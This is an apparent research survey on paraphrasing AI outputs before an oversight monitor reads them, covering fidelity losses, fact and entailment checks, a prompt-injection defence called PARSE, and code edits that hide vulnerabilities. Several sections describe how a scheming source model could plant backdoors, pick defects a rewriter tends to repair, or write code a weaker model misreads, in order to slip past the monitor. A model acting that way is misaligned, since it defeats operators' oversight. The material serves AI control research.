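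Most of the models made text more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it less certain. The bias was weaker when they simply paraphrased scientific findings. On average, 26.7% of those paraphrases sounded more certain, leaving about 24% that sounded less certain. Of the news rewrites, 39.7% sounded more certain and about 25% less certain. On radiology, however, Llama 3.3 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

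These rates include slight shifts, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean half the paraphrases would mislead a monitor. People often disagree about slight shifts. When 129 people judged 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini's judgements were closer to the group's average than a typical person's were, so it seems a reasonable judge of a question without a clear answer.

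The rates were also lower for whole documents. In 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match between the two versions. In full radiology findings, they changed 2% to 5%. Belem and colleagues haven't checked the matching step against human judgements, so they treat these figures as preliminary.

Larger models don't reliably preserve certainty better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of fewer news rewrites than Claude Haiku 4.5 (55.7% against 74.8%), but their rates were similar on radiology paraphrases (27.4% and 29.1%). In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best on both tasks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that a less powerful paraphraser might lose more detail, but doesn't measure this.

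Belem and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce the damage:

- Setting the temperature to zero made the distortion 9% to 20% worse. Most of the extra changes increased certainty.
- Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original degree of certainty reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining errors were about evenly split between too certain and too doubtful.

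The second result shows that checking averages isn't enough. An operator who measured only the average change in certainty would conclude that the prompt had worked, although four in ten paraphrases still differed from their originals.

When scientific findings were paraphrased repeatedly, most of the change happened in the first round, but radiology sentences kept changing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of doubt per word, so the models had more to weaken or drop, but the researchers didn't establish that this explained the difference.

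### Claims that get stronger, weaker or disappear

A rewriter can change more about a claim than its certainty. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) sorts the changes in rewritten paragraphs from computer science papers into six categories. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash lists the claims in the original paragraph, then looks for each one in the rewrite without being told which model wrote it. The examples below are invented.

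| Category | What happens to "The patch stops the overflow" |
|---|---|
| Kept | "With the patch, the overflow no longer occurs" |
| Strengthened | "The patch stops every kind of overflow" |
| Weakened | "The patch appears to stop the overflow" |
| Scoped | "The patch stops the overflow on Linux" |
| Retracted | "It is unclear whether the patch stops the overflow" |
| Dropped | No mention of the patch's effect |

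Because the list of claims comes from the original, this method can't detect claims the rewriter added. To find those, an operator would also have to list the claims in the rewrite and check them against the original.

GPT-6 Astra softened and retracted more claims than the other models in the comparison, whereas Belem and colleagues found the opposite tendency in most of their models. Two other models relabelled a sample of 762 claims, and both sets of labels also ranked Astra first for softening and retraction, though one model's labels showed only a small margin for softening. Retractions were rare, with 11 in the main set of labels for that sample. Too much doubt can mislead a monitor as much as too little, because it may make a well-founded, firm warning from the source model read like a vague possibility.

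The direction of a rewriter's errors may therefore change when an operator upgrades the model. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts and trained detectors to recognize the rewrites. A detector trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught 0.2% of GPT-5.4's. The experiment compared vocabulary and didn't measure fidelity, but it shows how much a vendor's models can change between generations. An operator who has measured one version's error rate should measure the next version's too.

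The wording of the instruction also matters. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), two models received carefully hedged paragraphs with the supporting data and a request to make the text "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal." All 45 revisions added unsupported numbers, added promotional language or removed hedges. A system that restricted revisions to the evidence reduced the share with these problems to between 60% and 63%. The paragraphs and data were synthetic, and the prompt came close to asking for exaggeration, so these rates are weak evidence of what would happen with a neutral request to reword.

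The results look better when the prompt asks the model to preserve the meaning. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers compared 282 rewritten scientific claims with the originals and found few changes in meaning. However, they disagreed about which claims had changed, so no automatic check could match all four researchers' judgments.

### Document editing in 52 professions

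*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests whether models can edit a document without damaging it. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming. It uses real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, along with related files that the model doesn't need.

Every editing task comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one, the model splits an accounting ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, and then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If *s* is the original document, *M* the model, and *x*→ and *x*← the two instructions, then

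$$t = M(s, x_{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t, x_{\leftarrow}), \qquad \text{score} = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}).$$

A perfect model restores the original and scores 100%. To calculate the similarity, Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each domain that breaks the document into its parts. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

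The main experiment ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits. The table shows the scores of six of the 19 models, and how many of their runs included at least one round trip that lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a loss of ten points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
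| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3% | 55.2% | 45.1% | 77.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4% | 46.1% | 35.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The first three were among the leading models of early 2026, and they lost about 25% of the document's content on average. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about 50%. Losses were greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Giving models tools to read files, write files and run code didn't help in the four cases Laban and colleagues tried, although their tool setup was basic.

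The kind of damage depended on the model. The researchers separated missing content from incorrect content by comparing the number of elements in the original and restored documents. Suppose a recipe starts with 20 ingredients and steps, comes back with 18, and scores 75%. The two missing elements account for 10 points of the 25-point loss, and the researchers attribute the other 15 to elements that are present but wrong. Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by the Claude models. A weak rewriter's errors may therefore be easier to catch, because counting elements can reveal that some are missing.

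Several differences limit how well these figures apply to paraphrasing. Paraphrasing takes one step, while the shortest test takes two. Most of the edits also reorganize a document, which Laban and colleagues found was harder for the models than local changes. However, the benchmark excludes free rewording, because nobody can write an instruction that restores the exact original. The models also did worse on ordinary prose than on structured formats, and the plans and explanations a monitor reads are mostly prose.

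Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models restoring the files almost perfectly after 20 edits. This is compatible with the refactoring studies, where about a quarter of rewrites changed a program's behaviour, because those studies asked models to write the code differently, while a reversible edit has to bring back the same code.

GPT-5.4 also lost less when it repeated the same edit and its reversal ten times, ending with 87.1%, than when the edits varied, ending with 66.9%. If paraphrasing behaves like a single repeated edit, most of the damage should come early. This happened with Belem and colleagues' scientific findings but not with their radiology reports.

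A round trip can also underestimate the damage, because the second step may repair an error made in the first. Laban and colleagues assume that this is unlikely, and they saw no sign of it when they inspected low-scoring documents. However, a document whose errors the model had repaired would score highly, so it wouldn't have been among them. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues show that a model can remove a bug from code by translating the code into English and back, so the assumption may not hold for code.

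### Why rare, severe errors are hard to notice

In individual runs, a model typically restored the document almost perfectly in many round trips, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These sudden losses made up at least 80% of the total loss for every model, although the average scores suggest a gradual decline. Better models had fewer sudden losses, and had them later.

A short trial can be misleading when errors are rare but severe. Suppose 5% of a rewriter's outputs contain a severe error and the rest are perfect. An operator who inspects ten outputs has a 60% chance of seeing no errors, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the operator would need to inspect 59 outputs.

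A severe error can also be a small part of a long text. If a report makes 200 claims and the rewriter reverses one, 99.5% of the claims are still correct, but the reversed claim may be the only one that matters for monitoring. A reviewer who checks 20 claims at random has a 10% chance of checking the reversed one.

Readers may also trust a rewrite more because it reads better. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) showed 20 specialists passages from research papers alongside versions that GPT-3.5 had improved. They generally rated the improved versions as easier to understand and more exciting. The study didn't test whether the improved passages still made the same claims.

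### Paraphrased messages between coding agents

A lost detail matters most when another system relies on it. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) note that AI agents often send one another free-form messages instead of using rigidly defined interfaces. If a paraphraser rewords such a message, the receiving agent has only the new wording to work from.

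Suppose one agent writes the part of a game that saves the scores and tells the next agent, "Scores are in `scores.json`, highest first." The paraphrase, "The game keeps its scores in a sorted file," is true but leaves out the file's name and the order of the scores. The next agent has to guess both, and if it guesses wrong, the program breaks.

Most readers would probably accept that paraphrase as a fair summary. To catch the loss, a check would have to look for the exact file name and sort order, not just compare the general meaning of the two messages.

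### Checking that the facts survive

The most direct check is to list the facts in the original before rewriting it and then look for each one afterwards. For the server example, the list might look like this:

| Type of fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and unit | 64 KB limit on headers |
| Entities | server, strict mode, buffer |
| Causal claim | Outside strict mode, accepting headers over 64 KB may cause an overflow |

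The misleading paraphrase about strict mode contains the number and all but one of the entities, and a loose search would match the last entity to "buffer overflows". Only checking the causal claim reveals the error. A search for the number alone would also accept "under 64 KB".

Pai (2026), in *PARSE*, built this check into a paraphrasing system meant to remove instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document to mislead an AI agent. The system works in four main steps:

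1. A model scores how much the document tries to direct its reader. If the score is low, the system makes an ordinary paraphrase and stops.
2. For the remaining documents, a model labels each sentence as factual, directive or mixed and extracts a list of facts from the factual ones.
3. A second model rewrites the document and has to keep every fact on the list.
4. A checker looks for each fact in the result. If any are missing, the rewriter gets one more try, with the missing facts named.

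Pai tested the system on 122 tasks using extracts from real financial, legal, medical, scientific and technical documents. A model generated the hidden instructions and the legitimate tasks, and nobody checked them by hand.

| Treatment | Hidden instruction succeeded | Agent completed its real task |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

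Ordinary paraphrasing made the agent less useful without clearly making it safer. PARSE reduced usefulness less and had the lowest attack rate, but the evidence for both advantages is weak. The drop in attacks from 25.4% to 15.6% had a p-value of 0.014, above the 0.0071 threshold Pai set to account for seven comparisons. The agent completed about five more of the 122 tasks with PARSE than with ordinary paraphrasing.

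It's also unclear how much of that gain came from checking facts. PARSE's main rewriter was Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the ordinary paraphrases came from the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. PARSE also used the shortcut in its first step for 59% of the documents, so it never extracted or checked their facts.

The check also can't detect added facts, only missing ones, and it can't detect the loss of a fact that was never on the list. Since the system extracts facts only from sentences it classifies as factual, it could miss a condition inside an instruction, such as "restart the server only if the queue is empty".

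A checker also needs a strict definition of what counts as the same fact. The instructions in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), which deals with edited research papers, are a useful template. An edit passes only if it keeps the same claims with the same strength and scope, the same numbers and the same sources. It can't add or remove a hedge, or turn an aim into an achievement. A second model from a different provider does the same check without seeing the first one's verdict, which makes the two less likely to miss the same errors.

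### Testing entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. A faithful rewrite and its original should entail each other. A model tests this by checking whether the original supports each sentence of the rewrite, and then whether the rewrite supports each sentence of the original.

| Original | Rewrite | Original entails rewrite? | Rewrite entails original? |
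|---|---|---|---|
| It is cold and wet | It is wet and cold | Yes | Yes |
| It is cold and wet | It is cold | Yes | No |
| It is cold and wet | It is cold and windy | No | No |
| The request may overflow the buffer | The request overflows the buffer | No | Yes |
| The input is safe in strict mode | The input is safe | No | Yes |
| The limit is 64 KB | The limit is 64 MB | No | No |

The second row shows why both directions need testing. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) counts a paraphrase as an error only if the original doesn't entail it. By that definition, "it is cold" is acceptable, even though it leaves out half of the information. A monitor could miss a vulnerability this way, because a paraphrase can omit it without saying anything false.

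Gogoulou and colleagues tested how well models find errors that do fit their definition. For each of 119 English sentences, a model saw two paraphrases and had to choose the one with the error. The researchers had inserted most of the errors by hand, for example by changing a number or date or reversing a negation. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged paraphrases that contained one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5.

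| Checker | Average F1 | Range across six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to judge entailment | 0.90 | no prompt needed |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.87 |

The entailment model did about as well as a general-purpose model many times its size. The smaller Llama model did no better than guessing on average, though it reached 0.87 when the prompt asked which paraphrase supported the original. So an operator who uses a weak trusted model as the checker may get good or useless results depending on a few words in the prompt. Newer small models may well do better, since these models all date from 2024 or earlier.

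Checking paraphrases in real oversight is harder than this test, because the checker gets a single paraphrase that is probably fine, whereas the models in the test knew that exactly one of two paraphrases was wrong. Suppose a rewriter damages 10 sentences out of 1,000, and a checker catches 90% of the damaged sentences but also flags 10% of the faithful ones. It would catch 9 errors and raise 99 false alarms, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. These rates are invented, but any check on a careful rewriter will face the same problem, because faithful sentences greatly outnumber damaged ones.

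### Asking both versions the same questions

In a third check, one model writes questions about the original, and another answers them twice in separate sessions, first using only the original and then using only the rewrite. If the answers differ, the rewrite has probably changed something.

For the server example, a good question is "What happens to a 100 KB header when strict mode is off?" The original implies that the server accepts it. The misleading paraphrase leaves this out, so the model should reply that the text doesn't give the answer. The instructions have to allow that reply, because otherwise the model may answer from general knowledge or guess.

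This check can reveal a lost condition only if one of the questions depends on it, and questions based on the original won't reveal claims that appear only in the rewrite. Writing a second set of questions from the rewrite and answering them from both versions helps find those added claims. Questions about what happens when a condition fails are especially useful, since an ordinary summary tends to describe the normal case.

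### Why similarity scores miss negation

A cheaper check turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close the two lists are. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

and a value near 1 means that the model treats the texts as nearly the same. An operator might accept any paraphrase above, say, 0.75.

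Comparing embeddings works badly for negation and hedging. Embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and a sentence and its negation tend to appear in similar surroundings. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) compared "Global warming is real" with three other sentences. They used MPNet, a widely used embedding model, and a version they had retrained on examples of negation and hedging.

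| Sentence compared with "Global warming is real" | MPNet | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| A flat denial, calling it a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| A doubtful version, saying that the evidence is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| An emphatic version, ruling out any doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

MPNet gave the direct contradiction the highest score of the three. A check with a threshold of 0.75 would accept the contradiction, and raising the threshold to 0.8 would mean accepting only the contradiction.

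The same weakness showed up in a search test where two queries differ only in a negation, and the model has to match each to the right document. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time, but MPNet did so 8.1% of the time. Retraining raised this to 40.6%, which still leaves most pairs wrong.

Laban and colleagues found similar problems with whole documents. They compared several general measures with their own domain-specific scores on nearly 10,000 edited documents. Embeddings and model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals. GPT-5.4 acting as a judge was the best general measure, but when the two versions of a document were of similar length, its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the domain-specific scores.

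The domain-specific programs did better by comparing individual ingredients, dates and amounts. However, Laban and colleagues treated those programs' scores as the correct answers, so the comparison doesn't show the programs' own errors. Such a program can only be written for documents with a predictable format. A source model could give its test results or configuration settings in that kind of format, but it will usually use free prose to explain why a change is safe.

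## When the monitor judges something other than what runs

The harm an unfaithful rewrite can do depends on which version the operators run. There are three possible arrangements:

- The monitor judges the rewrite, and the operators run the original. This keeps the stronger model's work intact and still shields the monitor from signals in the wording.
- The monitor judges the rewrite, and the operators run that same rewrite. Rewording then also removes signals meant for anyone who reads the code later, such as another AI agent.
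- The monitor judges the original, and the operators run a rewrite. This can happen by accident if another model tidies the code after the monitor has approved it.

| Fidelity error | Judge the rewrite, run the original | Judge and run the rewrite | Judge the original, run the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent repair | The flaw runs, and the monitor can't see it | The flaw is gone, but nobody learns that the source model wrote it | The monitor may reject a program over a flaw that would not have run |
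| Introduced defect | The monitor may reject a sound program | The rewriter's flaw runs unless the monitor catches it | The rewriter's flaw runs, and the monitor never sees it |
| Obscured defect | The flaw runs, and the rewrite hides it from the monitor | The flaw runs behind a misleading name or comment unless the monitor catches it | The monitor can see the flaw, which runs if the monitor misses it |

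A prose description can't run, so for obscured defects the last two columns apply only when the rewrite is code.

If the rewriter adds the missing slash to the path check, the security hole closes only if the operators run the rewrite instead of the original. But then they also have to run everything else the rewriter changed, and if the source model left the slash out on purpose, they lose a reason to trust it less.

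### What fidelity errors do to detection

A simple calculation shows how much the monitor loses by reading a rewrite. Suppose a defect survives rewriting with probability *s*. The monitor flags defective code with probability *d* and clean code with probability *f*. When the source model writes a defective program, the monitor flags the rewrite with probability

$$s\,d + (1-s)\,f.$$

If *s* is 0.9, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.05, detection falls from 80% to 72.5%. These values are invented, but the 10% loss implied by *s* is close to the 8.7% of known vulnerabilities that stopped crashing in LLM4Decompile's rewrites. Half a percentage point of the 72.5% is luck, because the monitor flags some repaired programs for other reasons.

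False alarms can change much more. If the rewriter adds a defect to a sound program with probability *g*, and the monitor flags these defects at the same rate *d*, it flags sound programs with probability

$$g\,d + (1-g)\,f.$$

With *g* at 20%, this is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%, four times the original 5%. In Dristi and Dwyer's tests, 19 to 35% of refactorings changed behaviour, depending on the model, though a monitor would not flag every such change.

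The table applies the same invented rates to 10,000 programs, 100 of which the source model made defective. It assumes that the rewriter adds defects only to sound programs.

| Arrangement | Source model's defects that run unflagged | Rewriter's defects that run unflagged | Alarms on programs the source model wrote correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 20 | 0 | 495 |
| Judge the rewrite, run the original | about 28 | 0 | 1,980 |
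| Judge and run the rewrite | 18 | 396 | 1,980 |
| Judge the original, run the rewrite | 18 | 1,881 | 495 |

Without rewriting, about one alarm in 7 concerns a program that the source model made defective, compared with about one in 28 when the monitor reads the rewrite.

If the operators run the rewrite that the monitor judged, they remove about ten of the source model's defects and add 396 of the rewriter's. These counts weight all defects equally, though a planted backdoor is probably worse than most accidental bugs. To run no more unflagged defects than they would with the original, the operators would need a rewriter that breaks fewer than about one sound program in 200. That threshold assumes the source model writes defects in 1% of programs. If it did so in 10%, the rewriter could break about one sound program in 19.

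### Why an average survival rate gives no guarantee

An average survival rate of 90% can hide a kind of defect that the rewriter often repairs. Suppose 80% of the defects in a test set depend on knowledge of the project and survive 99% of the time. The other 20% are small departures from familiar code, such as a missing check, and survive 54% of the time. The average is 90%, but the monitor catches 79% of the first kind and about 46% of the second.

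A source model planting a defect could use only the kind that the rewriter tends to repair, however rare that kind is in the test set. If the rewriter always repaired it, the monitor would raise an alarm 5% of the time, the same rate as for a sound program. Testing thousands more ordinary bugs would make the 90% average more precise but would not rule this out. A subtle defect that does survive may be harder for the monitor to recognize, which would lower *d* as well.

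Which kind of defect is most dangerous depends on which version runs. If operators run the original, the worst defect is one that the rewriter reliably fixes. If they run the rewrite, that defect does no harm, and the worst defect is one that survives rewriting and looks like ordinary code. Operators therefore need to know how often each kind of defect survives rewriting, and should worry most about the kinds that are detected least often.

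It is unclear how well a source model could exploit this. It would have to predict what a particular rewriter does, and Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues found that a model often repairs a bug in one run and leaves it in the next. However, their bugs were not planted, and a rewriter might more consistently repair a defect designed to invite repair.

### When a faithful rewrite still misleads

The formulas assume that if a defect survives the paraphrase, the monitor recognizes it as easily in the rewrite as in the original. That may be false even if the two versions behave identically.

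Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, tested AI agents on real codebases with known vulnerabilities. Each agent had to find the flaw and write an input that triggers it. The researchers collected 21 kinds of edits that programmers often make in C and C++, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash apply them to the codebases. They checked the results by running each project's own tests and replaying an input known to trigger the flaw.

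Across six combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate was 32.8% on the original code and 20.4% on the edited code. The strongest combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex, fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which made the edits, solved only 26.7% of the original tasks. So a weaker model's edits can make a stronger model miss flaws that are still there.

A small code change can be enough to make an agent miss a vulnerability. Two real versions of Mongoose, a networking library, contained the same flaw. In the later version, a programmer had moved the code that copies and sends data into its own function, which put two related calls in separate files. The agent found the flaw in the earlier version, but in the later one it followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

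Zhu and colleagues also tried simpler, more mechanical edits on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Reformatted | 66.7% |
| `if`–`else` turned into `switch` | 65.0% |
| Comments removed | 58.3% |
| Unused code inserted | 53.3% |
| Programmers' edits, average of 21 kinds | 36.8% |
| Loops turned into recursion | 31.6% |
| Variables and functions renamed | 23.3% |

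(A recursive function repeats a step by calling itself.) Changing only the layout did no harm. Renaming did the most harm, although Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to confusing names, which a careful rewriter would avoid.

With four times the default budget, the agent's success rate was still about 20 percentage points lower on the edited code. In six tasks that the researchers examined closely, the agent usually hadn't run out of budget. In 80% of the failed runs, it submitted an input that triggered no flaw and stopped. Letting the agent rewrite the code before analysing it helped little. Even when it knew which edit DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had made, it regained only 3.5 percentage points on average.

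Some edits made flaws easier to find. Adding locks around shared data raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%, but the same kind of edit lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 63.3% to 30.0%. An operator therefore can't assume an edit that helps one monitor will help another.

There are several reasons to think that these figures overstate the effect on a monitor:

- Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. They may have picked versions that happened to suit the agent, so almost any substantial change would look harmful. In a small test on four tasks, reversing the direction of an edit also lowered the success rate, which fits this explanation.
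- The original projects are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The edits could have made familiar code unfamiliar, whereas code that a source model has just written is new to the monitor anyway.
- Some edits added checks on memory operations or return values. The known input still triggered the flaw, but the new checks may have blocked other inputs that would also have done so, which would make the task harder for any reader. Project tests can't rule this out.
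- A monitor only has to suspect a flaw, while these agents had to trigger it.

The evidence on reasoning text is more reassuring. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) used logs of an agent playing a text game about finding and moving household objects. Each log had 30 steps, and a judge model had to identify the one step with a deliberately inserted error. In 285 logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrased the agent's reasoning at that step, which averaged about 40 words. The paraphraser was given only the passage it was rewriting.

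GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, gains small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals make a loss of more than about three points unlikely. Removing the reasoning from the whole log lowered accuracy by 42 to 46 points, so the judges did use it, but they didn't depend on its exact wording.

Individual verdicts were less stable than the averages. GPT-4.1 named a different step in 44 of the 285 logs after the paraphrase, but the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out, with 16 answers going from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. When DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrased the step before the error instead, GPT-4.1 changed 37 answers, so much of the change may be ordinary inconsistency.

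The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Xu and Gao |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Whole codebases | Log of one agent's 30 steps |
| Typical amount changed | 154 to 7,215 lines, depending on the edit | About 40 words in one step |
| Kind of change | How the code is organized, and sometimes its checks | Wording of the claims, which stay in place |
| Reader's task | Find a flaw and trigger it | Name the faulty step, knowing that one exists |
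| Check on fidelity | Project tests and the known triggering input | 60 pairs compared by hand, with no material difference |

The size of an edit probably doesn't fully explain its effect. Zhu and colleagues found no strong link between the two. Replacing manually managed memory with objects that free their own memory lowered success the most, by an average of 63% relative to the original, even though it typically changed only 368 lines.

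Organization seems more important, because a reader looking for a flaw in a large program often has to connect code in several places, and moving one part can hide the connection. Xu and Gao's paraphrases left every action and observation in the log unchanged, and the faulty claim stayed in the same step. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is tentative.

Two other studies suggest that the problem with code extends beyond agents that have to trigger a flaw. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tests how well models explain vulnerabilities, which is closer to a monitor's job. Changes that preserved the code's meaning lowered the models' reasoning score by 26.7%, or by 14.5% when the prompt included guidance based on a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

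In *A Jagged Frontier* (2026), coding agents had to repair software after similar changes. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the least affected models with one set of agent software and the most affected with another. An operator would need to test a monitor with the tools it will use.

A fall in *d* can lower detection more than losing defects in rewriting does. If *d* fell by 36%, the average relative drop that Zhu and colleagues report, it would go from 80% to 51%. With *s* still at 0.9, detection would then be about 46% instead of 72.5%. Even if the rewriter preserved every defect, detection would rise only to 51%. This is an illustration, since nobody has measured such a drop in an oversight monitor.

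### Who wrote the defect

A monitor that reads only the rewrite can't tell whether a defect came from the source model or the rewriter. In the invented example of 10,000 programs, 90 of the source model's defects survive rewriting and the rewriter adds 1,980 of its own, so a defect in a rewrite has only about a 4% chance of coming from the source model.

Lohrbeer (2025), in *Improved Monitoring of Backdoor Insertion During Code Refactoring*, reported that 41% of honest refactorings counted as backdoored. However, he had only 60 samples and counted any difference in behaviour as a backdoor, a definition he considers inadequate.

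Operators who blame the wrong model might restrict or retrain a source model over a bug it didn't write. They might also get used to blaming the rewriter and dismiss the rare alarm that exposes a real backdoor.

To find out who wrote a defect, somebody has to look for it in the original.

| Where the defect appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Original and rewrite | The source model wrote it, and the rewriter kept it |
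| Rewrite only | The rewriter introduced it |
| Original only | The rewriter repaired or obscured it |

The monitor's alarm prompts a search only in the first two cases. If the defect appears only in the original, the monitor may never raise an alarm, so an operator who checks originals only after an alarm will miss most silent repairs. Routine equivalence checks, such as differential testing, can catch some of them.

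Even with both versions available, it can be unclear which model is responsible for a defect. If the source model gives a function a misleading name and the rewriter changes the code to match the name, the defect appears only in the rewrite, but the source model helped cause it. A source model could do this deliberately by writing correct code that a weaker model is likely to misread. An operator could look for this by checking whether the rewriter makes unusually many errors on one source model's code.

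Looking at the original also exposes the monitor to the wording that the operators wanted to hide from it. They could instead have a separate reviewer or an automatic tool compare the two versions and tell the monitor only where the defect came from. But the reviewer would then be exposed to any signal in the wording.

### The same problem in compilers

Programmers have dealt with a similar mismatch for decades, because compilers also rewrite code. A person reviews the source code, but the computer runs the compiler's translation of it. This corresponds to judging the original and running the rewrite.

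Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how a compiler could add a backdoor that nobody would find in any source code. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, did it in three steps:

1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept an extra password that he knew. The login program's source code stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code could see the change.
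2. He added a second change, which made the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both changes when compiling it.
3. He compiled this version once, installed the result, and removed both changes from the source code.

From then on, anyone who recompiled the clean source would get a compiler with the backdoor, because the installed compiler would reinsert it. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have used any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler.

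Thompson's compiler was deliberately malicious, whereas operators choose a rewriter because they trust it. A closer parallel is a well-meaning compiler that removes a protection by accident. Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues (2005), in *WYSINWYX*, whose title stands for "What You See Is Not What You eXecute", give an example from a login program:

`memset(password, '\0', len);`
`free(password);`

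The first line overwrites the password with zeros, and the second releases the memory that held it. Because the program never reads the zeros, a compiler may delete the first line to save time. The password then stays in memory, where an attacker might find it, even though the source code appears to erase it.

Howard (2002) reported in *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work* that Microsoft had found such a case during a security review of Windows earlier that year. Programmers have since devised ways to stop compilers from deleting the line, but Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues found in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* that some of these don't work.

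The compiler hasn't broken the rules of C, since the program's ordinary output is unchanged. The two versions differ only if leftover memory counts as observable behaviour, and for a password it should. A rewriter could delete the same line because it looks redundant, and a test that compared only outputs would miss the deletion.

Reading the compiled program can also settle questions that the source code leaves open. In another example from Balakrishnan and colleagues, a C function uses a variable before giving it a value, so the source code doesn't show whether the function returns 1 or 2. One compiler reserved space for the variable by storing a number there, which was always 5, so the compiled function always returned 1.

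Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore argued for analysing the program that runs. *What you see is not what you eXecute* (Balakrishnan and Reps, 2010) describes a tool that did this for device drivers, the programs that let a computer use its hardware. Without source code, the tool found bugs that source-code tools had already discovered, and it raised few false alarms. This shows that analysing compiled programs can work, but not that the tool found flaws the source-code tools had missed.

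In oversight, following this advice means having the monitor judge whichever version runs. Operators who run the source model's original expose the monitor to any signals in its wording, but those who run the rewrite also run the rewriter's mistakes.

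## Checking that rewritten code behaves like the original

Operators can compare the text of the original and rewritten code, run both, or try to prove that they always behave the same way. The stronger checks catch more changes in behaviour, but they take more work and apply to fewer programs.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | The text of both versions | A number from 0 to 1 | It ignores what the code does |
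| Existing tests | The rewrite and a list of expected results | Pass or fail | Inputs that nobody thought to test |
| Differential fuzzing | Both versions and a source of inputs | Inputs on which they differ, if it finds any | Differences that appear on very few inputs |
| Symbolic checking | Both versions, turned into logical formulas | A proof, an input on which they differ, or no answer | Long loops, large programs and calls to outside services |

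### Why no check works for every program

No checker can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. Such a checker would solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

To see the connection, take any program *Q* and an input *x*, and write two more programs:

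- *A* prints 0 and stops.
- *B* runs *Q* on *x*, throws away the result, prints 0 and stops.

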